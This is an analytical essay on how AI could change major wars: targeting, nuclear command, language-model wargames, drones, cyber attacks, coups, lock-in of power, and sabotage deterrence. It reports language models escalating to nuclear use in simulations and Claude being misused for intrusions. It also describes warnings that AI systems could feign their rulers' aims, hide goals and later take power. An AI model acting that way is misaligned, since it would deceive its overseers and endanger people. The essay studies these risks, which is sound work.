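Supporters of military AI argue that better targeting would reduce casualties. This is plausible for any single strike. In 1945, bombers burned whole Japanese cities partly because they could not reliably hit the factories inside them. A missile that destroys one power station leaves the surrounding district standing. That precision might also remove a reason to use a nuclear warhead that would set a city on fire.

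The total number of deaths also depends on how many strikes there are:

*civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike*

If better targeting halves the deaths per strike but faster targeting triples the number of strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. The number of targets Israel identified reportedly rose more than 700-fold, though not every target leads to a strike. Precision also doesn't protect people whom software or an analyst has wrongly identified as targets. In the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. Arab News notes that the United States has not disclosed whether AI played a part, so the strike is not evidence for or against AI targeting.

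Precise weapons could make a limited war less deadly if governments used them only to make fewer mistakes in a war they would have fought anyway. But governments that expect a less deadly war may also be more willing to start one.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises still allow AI to filter the data, write the assessment and draft the options that a leader sees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that this integration is under way without the safety frameworks to manage it.

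AI could also make nuclear warning safer. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automatic, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and broke protocol by not reporting the warning as a confirmed strike. Software that compared the satellite signal with radar and weather data might have reached the same conclusion in seconds.

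But fewer false alarms do not guarantee fewer mistaken launches:

*mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI cuts false alarms from ten a year to one. If leaders come to trust the system, and the chance that they act on any given false alarm rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, the yearly risk that they act on one doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Luckily, Petrov distrusted his equipment. People would be much less likely to distrust a system that had a perfect record for twenty years.

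Developers also have little real data for training AI to recognize a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever faced one. They would have to train it on simulations, and Garcia warns that such systems can behave unpredictably outside their training data. It is probably safest to use AI to give people more evidence that an alarm is false, and never to let the software confirm an alarm on its own.

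In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Whether the opportunities outweigh the risks depends largely on rules that governments have yet to agree on. At their Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no time frame for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

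### When language models play national leaders

Several research teams have asked language models to make decisions in imaginary crises. In an early and influential experiment, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now obsolete, play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose daily from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another language model described the results. All five models escalated at first. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

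Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. About 1 in 400 of its actions was nuclear. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that alarm about such models is premature, but they tested only one weak model, with ten simulations per setting, which is not enough to show that these changes work generally.

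In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Threats to attack the enemy's homeland with nuclear weapons occurred in 76 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom worked either, since the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. (A press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026),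 gives the 95 percent as the share with nuclear threats, but Payne's paper gives the same figure for tactical use.)

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, but the game raised it to the maximum under a rule that occasionally replaces a player's move with a more extreme one. Payne had included this rule to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but it used them in every game with a time limit, when running out of time meant defeat.

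Jensen's team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got very different results by asking single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Eight models, again including GPT-5.2, answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined share of threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

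Part of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent comes from how Payne counts. The 95 percent is the share of games in which nuclear use happened at least once, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Reaching 95 percent would take a chance of about 9 percent per decision. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game design, which gave the models a rival to beat, a position to defend and, in 12 of the games, a deadline. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and his conclusion that the models lack a human-like nuclear taboo goes further than such games can support.

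The models' answers also vary between repetitions and depend on details that should matter less. In Jensen's study, all five repetitions agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models read the same history of nine rounds of escalation and only the language of the prompt changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

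These results don't show how often a real government would use nuclear weapons. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team gave human experts the same test, so it is unknown whether models are more aggressive than people in these settings. In an earlier game about a crisis between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than human experts. Real leaders also have generals who object, allies to consult and people they know in the cities at risk. Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and governments don't propose to let these models decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

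The experiments are more useful as warnings about how AI advice could mislead leaders. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI matters most through its effect on how humans think about escalation. For about a quarter of Jensen's questions, an official who wanted a nuclear threat on the list of options could get one by asking the same model again. If the official showed a president only that answer, the president could not tell that the other four were milder.

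### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide most of the nuclear powers' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because an enemy does not know where they are. Satellites that can image the ground through cloud, underwater sensors, and AI that analyzes their data could make both easier to find. As of 2026, there is no public evidence that any country can track all of another's submarines or mobile missiles, though a country that could would keep that secret.

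Finding a launcher once is not enough. If it drives away at speed *v* for a time *t* after the last sighting, it could be anywhere in an area of:

*area to search = π(vt)²*

A truck that moves at 60 km per hour during the 30-minute flight of a long-range missile could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. An attacker would need around 86 warheads of 100 kilotons to flatten that area, when each flattens about 33. But if AI could follow the truck continuously and correct the missile's aim until two minutes before impact, the area would shrink to 13 square kilometres and one warhead would be enough. (Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker, and can hide in tunnels, which doesn't.)

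Large submarine fleets would be harder to wipe out than small ones. If each submarine at sea had a 90 percent chance of being found and sunk, independently of the others, a country with ten at sea would have a 35 percent chance of losing them all. A single survivor could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A country with one at sea, as Britain normally has, would have a 90 percent chance of losing it. A breakthrough in detection would probably endanger many submarines at once, so the larger fleet's advantage would be smaller than these figures suggest.

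Even the fear that an enemy might soon destroy its missiles on the ground would give a government reason to launch them on the first warning of an attack, as China may be preparing to do, or to build many more. In a crisis, it might even fire first. Better tracking of missiles therefore makes nuclear war more likely, and larger if arsenals grow in response. Defenders can also use AI, for example to place decoys or plan less predictable patrols, and a decoy truck is far cheaper than the satellites needed to distinguish it from a real one.

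### Drones in very large numbers

Maas and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons date back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and that dozens of navies have long had guns that shoot down missiles without waiting for a human. The recent change is in price and quantity. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, and a simple one costs a few hundred dollars. Most still have a human pilot, but software increasingly steers them over the last stretch to the target when jamming cuts the radio link.

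Drones could kill very large numbers of people if armies used them against civilians. At ten drones for each death, it would take 270 million drones to match the 27 million direct deaths in the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues simulated. At $500 each, the drones would cost $135 billion, which a superpower could afford, so Maas and colleagues' argument from cost is getting weaker. Their argument that so many would be hard to produce still holds. Delivery is an even harder problem, because small battery-powered drones usually fly only 10 or 20 km and someone has to bring them within that distance of their targets. Killing a tenth of humanity at the same rate would take eight billion drones.

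The more likely effect is a longer war. A country that can replace lost weapons cheaply and loses fewer soldiers has less reason to stop fighting. Drones can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases that held long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the same raid during a nuclear crisis could look like the start of a disarming strike.

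### Cyber attack on infrastructure

Hackers have already caused wartime blackouts without AI. In December 2015, an attack that Ukraine blamed on Russia cut power to about 230,000 customers for several hours. In 2017, the NotPetya software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did roughly $10 billion in damage. AI makes hacking faster. Anthropic reported that in 2025 a group linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to do most of the work in a campaign to break into about 30 organisations.

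A cyberattack does lasting harm only if it destroys machinery. Engineers can often restore a damaged computer system from copies within days or weeks, but American researchers showed in 2007 that computer commands alone could wreck a large generator. If an attacker ruined many large transformers, the blackout could last as long as one caused by an electromagnetic pulse. Nobody has done this on a national scale. AI would also help defenders find and repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit, so it could favor either side.

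Cyber attacks also make wars harder to stop. RAND notes that armed forces now depend on commercial satellites, cloud services and undersea cables, which makes it difficult to tell who attacked and why. If a satellite carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear warnings, a government that loses contact with it cannot easily tell which of the two the attacker wanted to disrupt. A ceasefire is also hard to verify when either side can blame a new attack on criminals.

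### Weapons designed with AI

AI can help people design weapons as well as aim them. Arab News describes an Anthropic report on a group in northern Yemen that tried to use Claude to develop guided rockets, including a missile with a claimed range of 2,000 km. Anthropic closed the accounts and found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. Building a missile still requires engines, fuel and many tests, so AI advice would speed up the work but not replace it.

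Biological weapons are more worrying because a small quantity can multiply. In 2025, researchers in California used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Designing a virus that spreads among people and kills many of them would be much harder, and no public evidence shows that anyone has done it. If someone did, the virus could kill more people than all the drones and cyberattacks in a war combined.

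Such a virus would still be a poor weapon for most governments because it would spread to allies, neutral countries and the attacker's own people. An attacker could try to vaccinate its population first, but other countries might notice, and the virus could mutate until the vaccine failed. A government that expects to survive the war therefore has good reasons not to release one. Those reasons would matter less to a government facing certain defeat, and they would not prevent an accidental release if bombs hit a laboratory that stored the virus. The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection system, so rivals cannot easily reassure one another that they have no such weapons.

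### What would remain after the fighting

Most AI-enabled weapons would stop working soon after the armies maintaining them collapsed. Small drones' batteries last less than an hour, and larger systems need fuel, spare parts and communications. Mines are an exception, since simple ones still kill farmers decades after a war. Designers could make smart mines safer than older ones by having them switch themselves off, but the explosive would remain if that mechanism failed. AI-enabled weapons could also remain in use for longer if automated factories kept building them, though the factories' main lasting effect might be to help a victor hold power.

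Weapon designs and software could remain in use long after a war's hardware was gone. Anyone with a copy of a defeated country's drone software could keep using and improving it. Drones need only commercial parts, and a harmful virus might one day need little more than laboratory equipment, whereas building a nuclear weapon from a stolen design still takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. After a long war, many more groups could probably make drones and harmful viruses than before it. A virus that became established in the population could also keep killing for generations, and survivors without working laboratories would have trouble making a vaccine.

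Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If someone did, the effect on the taboo against using them would depend on what followed. If one small explosion forced an army to retreat and nothing worse happened, other governments would conclude that nuclear weapons win battles, and more of them would want some. If the first use led to the loss of several cities, survivors might fear the weapons even more than people do now. Jensen and colleagues worry that the taboo could also weaken without any explosion, if software that readily suggests nuclear threats makes them seem a normal part of diplomacy.

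Only engineered pathogens seriously challenge the view that some people would survive. Better tracking and faster escalation could cause a nuclear war but would not make the warheads more destructive, and even firing every existing warhead would most likely leave survivors. Drones could not reach most of the world's villages. Cyber attacks could bring down industries, but a billion or more people already live by subsistence farming. A pathogen could spread wherever people travelled, and war would disrupt the hospitals and laboratories that might stop it. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach islands that had closed their ports and groups that met no outsiders, and kill nearly everybody it infected. It is hard to rule out that a designed virus could do this, but the evidence that anyone could make one is much weaker than the evidence that people would survive a nuclear war.

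## Could victory in a war fought with AI weapons settle who holds power for good?

Victory in a war fought with the AI weapons of 2026 probably could not settle who holds power for good, because every government still depends on soldiers, workers and successors it cannot fully control. Much more advanced AI might remove that dependence, but a victor would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and keep its own AI systems obedient for generations. The case that this is possible rests almost entirely on argument, since no ruler has ever had such systems.

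### Why earlier victories faded

Conquerors die, and their successors quarrel or change course. Alexander the Great's generals were fighting over his empire within two years of his death in 323 BC. The Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe for more than forty years after 1945, until a new generation of leaders decided not to use force to keep it.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin, and a general strike brought down their government within days. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in 1991, elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

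Rivals catch up, too. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its scientists had built with the help of stolen American designs.

### How AI could remove these limits

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end a ruler's need for willing people. The paper is about coups, but a conqueror also needs people willing to enforce his rule, and needs more of them. By a common rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Policing eight billion people would take 160 million, several times the number in all the world's armies, and only machines could plausibly make up the difference.

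The coup paper describes how a democracy might build such a force without anyone planning a dictatorship. During a confrontation with a rival, officials buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody wants to delay. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. A partly automated army could be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have seized power when they could keep other units from intervening. A war could therefore endanger freedom inside the winning country, even if that country fought to defend it.

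Automated labour would weaken the other check. A strike works because the ruler cannot replace the strikers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. Such robots cannot yet match people at most jobs. If they could, a ruler could keep factories and power stations running without anyone's consent, and later discard the supporters who had helped win the war.

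AI could also search messages, payments and camera footage for signs of a plot, work that now takes many police officers and informers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a ruler might eventually not need to watch anyone, because a population designed to approve of the ruler would not want to rebel. He expects most new minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people could probably learn to choose their children's preferences too.

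A lead in AI might grow where the American nuclear lead shrank, because AI systems can help to build their successors. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, its systems' capability doubles every *d* months, and the rival follows the same path. Then:

*leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/d)*

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind the United States in AI. If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. Both doubling times are invented. The advantage grows only while progress is speeding up, so it would shrink again if research ran into limits.

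MacAskill argues that an institution enforced by AI systems could outlast the deaths of its rulers and changes in people's ideas. A dominant power could train an AI system to understand and uphold a constitution, then give it authority over the military and police machines. The power would store copies of the system in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, the original could check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A dictator might instead leave a close imitation of himself in charge, or use new medicine to live far longer.

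The table compares these possibilities with what exists.

| Limit on past rulers | How advanced AI might remove it | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse orders | Robots that obey one commander | Millions of drones, mostly with human pilots |
| Workers strike | Machines that can do almost any job | Automation of some tasks |
| Opponents organise in secret | Constant automated surveillance | Wide use of cameras and censorship, with human police |
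| Rivals catch up | Automated research that widens a lead | Leading countries months apart in 2025 |
| Rulers die and ideas change | AI systems that enforce old instructions | Nothing comparable |

The direct evidence is thin. Forethought says the coup risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It points to experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their aims until they could act on them, but acknowledges that this deception was basic and easy to discover. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls his account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since developed the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*, but it still concerns machines that nobody has built.

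In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin reviews many such scenarios and rates a totalitarian conquest of the world as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare. He says his ratings come from intuition.

### From ten years in power to a million

A victor would not have to secure permanent power at once. In what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*, a world government first makes sure of ten years in office. It uses those years to secure another twenty, then uses the twenty to secure another forty. If *f₁* is the chance of losing power in the first period, *f₂* in the second and so on, then:

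*chance of still ruling after n periods = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)*

Suppose a regime's time in power is divided into periods, with the first lasting 10 years and each later one lasting twice as long as the one before. If the chance of losing power is 10 percent in every period, the regime has a 48 percent chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years, and a 17 percent chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, but zero chance of lasting forever. If the chance of losing power instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk in each period to keep shrinking, even though the periods get longer.

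MacAskill gives some reasons why such a victory might settle who holds power for good. Once people had invented nearly everything there was to invent, new technology would no longer upset the order. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies. A reader of his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objects that designing new minds and altering existing ones would make societies less stable. That seems right if many groups can do this, but less so if one ruler decides who may.

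The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "value lock-in" covers two very different processes. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition among many groups might gradually favour whichever values were fittest. Only the first could follow directly from winning a war.

### Why a growing lead could start the war

If a lead in AI might become permanent, rivals have a reason to attack before it does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this argument, defining *superintelligence* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, or dominate those rivals with weapons that stayed below the nuclear threshold.

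*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The attacks could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. The hope is that neither side will attempt to gain dominance if each expects this response.

A simple inequality shows when sabotage would tempt a government that weighs only the largest harms:

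*s × q × D > w × N*

Here *q* is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise lead to domination, *s* is the chance that sabotage prevents this, and *D* is the harm of being dominated. *w* is the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war, and *N* is the harm of that war. Suppose *q* is 20 percent, *s* is 50 percent, and the government considers domination as bad as nuclear war. It would then favour sabotage if it thought *w* was below 10 percent.

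The main criticisms concern these terms. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead in AI would necessarily be decisive, which lowers *q*. They also point out that a country can rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere, which lowers *s*. The chance of escalation could be high, since the United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of escalation.

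Governments would also have to estimate *q* from poor information. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. Rivals may also disagree about whether superintelligence is coming. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects China to watch American projects closely, but doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence seems to him more common among influential people in China than in America.

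Another objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to block hacking and other covert attacks, only missile strikes would still work, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

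In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Russia, for example, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models, even if no one had heard of MAIM. They think agreed warnings, inspections and a known sequence of responses would make attacks less likely. Even if the threats did not stop a determined rival, they would force it to spend money on defences. They also expect states to have time to act, because in most projections they know of, the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months to years, and large data centres are hard to hide underground.

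This reply is convincing about the temptation to strike, which would exist under any policy. Its claim that states could keep sabotage limited is less convincing, because a government that cannot tell how advanced a rival's project is may also misread the rival's warnings. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that any such plan depends on outsiders being able to detect dangerous progress and stop it before superintelligence arrives.

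### What could undo the victory

Nuclear weapons are probably the greatest obstacle to a victor holding power for good. Wildeford and Delaney think rivals could likely protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a country with better AI. AI may make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, but the victor would have to destroy nearly all of them on its first attempt, without being able to practice against a real enemy. A state that could still destroy ten of the victor's cities would keep control of its own affairs. More likely, the victor would dominate most countries but not a few nuclear-armed ones.

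Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If they are right, deterrence would no longer be an obstacle, and the other obstacles are weaker.

Enemies could narrow the victor's lead by stealing its AI models. A trained model is a set of numbers in files, so a thief can copy it. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In a comment on their essay, a defender of MAIM replied that such theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it reduces the gap. But a stolen model still needs many chips to run on, so a victor that controlled the chip factories could stay far ahead even if its enemies had the files.

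Winning coalitions also tend to split. The allies of 1945 had fallen out so badly by 1948 that the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Partners in an AI victory would each want their own systems and a veto over everyone else's. MacAskill suggests that AI-enforced treaties could bind them, but each partner would need proof that the others' military machines would obey the treaty. He expects such proof to require advances in reading an AI system's aims from its internal numbers.

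The machines might not stay under the ruler's control either. Forethought warns that a leader could seize power with AI systems that only appear to share his aims, and that those systems might later take power for themselves. Hackers could also take control of an automated army, especially if one supplier had built all of it and every machine had the same flaw. Either event would bring down the old ruler, but power might pass to the machines or the hackers rather than return to the population.

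### Authoritarian victors, liberal victors and settlements

An authoritarian victory could be especially bad. MacAskill thinks people who fight their way to dictatorship are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and nobody could make a world dictator listen to an opposing argument. But ordinary dictatorships sometimes end after the dictator dies. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime in Spain, but after Franco died in 1975 the new king supported a transition to democracy, and Spain held free elections in 1977. An AI system with orders to preserve Franco's regime, and an army that obeyed it, could have prevented that transition. An authoritarian victory would remain reversible while the regime still needed human soldiers and officials, and while its successors were free to change its rules.

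A liberal victor would probably govern better, but it could make its own mistakes permanent. In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 American states, and amending the constitution required the consent of three quarters of all states. The slave states could therefore legally block abolition, and overcoming them took a civil war. A machine that perfectly enforced the constitution of 1860 might have kept slavery in place much longer.

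A liberal victory would stay reversible only if there were limits on who commands the machines. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that governments buy it from several suppliers, and that the systems refuse illegal orders. It also proposes remote off-switches under human control. Most of these safeguards would have to be in place before the fighting, because a government that feared defeat would be reluctant to adopt them. Voters would also need to keep the power to remove the people in command and to amend the rules the machines enforced.

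A negotiated settlement would leave several powers in place, so no single set of rulers or values could control everyone. Both sides might accept an AI-enforced treaty to avoid a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a bargain based on mutual sabotage could lock in the current balance of power and remove the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. If defence became much easier than attack, each government might also keep its territory indefinitely, however badly it treated the people there.

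The simplest way to keep a settlement reversible is to give it an end date. Forethought's proposals for keeping humanity's options open include explicitly temporary commitments. For instance, a treaty might last twenty years, after which the enforcing machines would lose their authority unless both sides renewed the treaty. The drawback is that the two sides may fail to agree on a replacement, as happened when New START lapsed in February 2026.

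## How would a major war change the later development of AI?

A major war would probably delay advanced AI if it stopped Taiwan's chip plants or wrecked the industrial economies. If it left both intact, it might speed AI up. It could also change which country was ahead and how carefully developers worked. One war could do several of these at once, so its effect on the risk of a later AI catastrophe is unclear.

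### Where the chips and data centres are

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips needed to train and run AI models, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Nearly all of these come from one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, warns that even days or weeks without its output would affect prices and supplies around the world.

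TSMC also leads the wider market for chips made under contract, which includes much simpler ones. Its share reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that demand for AI servers had filled TSMC's production lines for two of its newest generations of chip, leaving little spare capacity even in peacetime.

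The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. By the end of that year, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A missile that hit one of the largest sites would therefore destroy more computing capacity now than it would have then.

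### How a war could delay AI

An enemy could stop Taiwan's chip plants without bombing them. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and a blockade could cut off fuel and chemicals together. Existing chips elsewhere would keep running, so AI development would slow down rather than stop. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a war halts production for three years. The stock would stay flat when it would otherwise have grown eightfold, which puts hardware three years behind. AI itself would fall behind by less, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the chips they had. (The doubling time and the length of the halt are invented.)

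Replacing the plants would take years. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production about four and a half years later, with its suppliers working normally. The United States wants to make 40 percent of the advanced chips it needs by the end of Trump's term, which Taiwan calls impossible. The Stimson Center thinks that matching Taiwan's skilled workforce and cluster of suppliers would probably take decades. A wartime government might get some chips much sooner, because it would accept expensive ones. It would have more trouble if the war also cut off ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

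On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). A Georgia Tech analysis calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. Iranian state media later named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets.

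Strikes on the Gulf during the Iran war disrupted banks and businesses, but they probably did little to slow AI. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that commentators were wrong to declare the end of the Gulf's AI ambitions. A few damaged sites matter little when there are many others and factories can supply new chips. A war between the United States and China could destroy far more data centres and also stop the supply of replacement chips.

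A full nuclear exchange would also kill many of the people who know how to build AI, since large numbers of them work around San Francisco and Beijing, both plausible targets. AI development would have to wait for industry to recover, which could take decades even if one industrial region survived. Copies of research papers and trained models would still exist in many countries, so developers could build on earlier work. To do so, they would need disks that were still readable and chips to run the models.

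### How a war could speed AI up

War, or the fear of it, can also bring money and urgency to AI development. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh, 2022) notes that the Cold War accelerated the development of rockets and computers. At the height of the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union spent about 75 percent of their economic output on the war. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI computing in 2026, or 2 percent of US output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A government that feared war could afford several times as much.

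More spending would not quickly increase the supply of chips, though, because manufacturing capacity is limited. Worldwide investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that building computing power any faster would require dramatic economic changes. A long war might bring such changes, but the new chip factories could be finished only after the war ended.

Taking over existing chips would be much quicker than building new data centres. Epoch AI points out that a large part of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading AI developers. If one project used 10 percent of a country's AI chips and the government raised its share to 50 percent, the project would immediately have five times as much computing power. At the current pace, the computing power of the world's largest data centre takes about 16 months to grow that much. A government could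 make this jump only once, but it might do so at the most dangerous time.

AI development would also become more military. Clare cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget, and he did not think there was a military AI arms race at the time. The technology companies now spend more than a hundred times that $5 billion on computing, so a wartime government would probably take over or hire existing developers.

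A government at war may pass over the most advanced technology if it does not expect it to be ready in time. In 1942, the United States started a crash programme that built an atomic bomb in about three years, while the German army gave up control of nuclear research because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. A government that expected a short war might likewise spend its money on drones and targeting software rather than on more general AI. It would be more likely to back general AI if its advisers expected a decisive system within a year or two.

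Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. As far as anyone knows, nobody told the American president that physicists on the atomic bomb project had feared a runaway reaction, according to the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The physicists correctly calculated that this would not happen, but outsiders had no chance to check their work. Two rival AI projects working in secret would have the same problem, and each might cut its safety tests because it feared the other was moving faster.

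### Which country would be ahead

A war could change who builds advanced AI as well as when. American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies, but they depend on Taiwan for new chips. American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips, which gives China a strong reason to make its own. If both countries lost Taiwan's output and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC kept working, the American lead in computing power would probably shrink, although it could take years to disappear. Chinese forces might capture TSMC's plants in Taiwan, but China would struggle to run them without foreign machines, parts and engineers.

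A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could have a larger effect. If it left China with the largest intact economy, China would probably also have the strongest surviving AI industry. People who expect a democratic government to use advanced AI better than China's would will consider this a serious loss. Others may care more about whether any government has a large enough lead to take its time over safety.

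### Would the war end cooperation or force an agreement?

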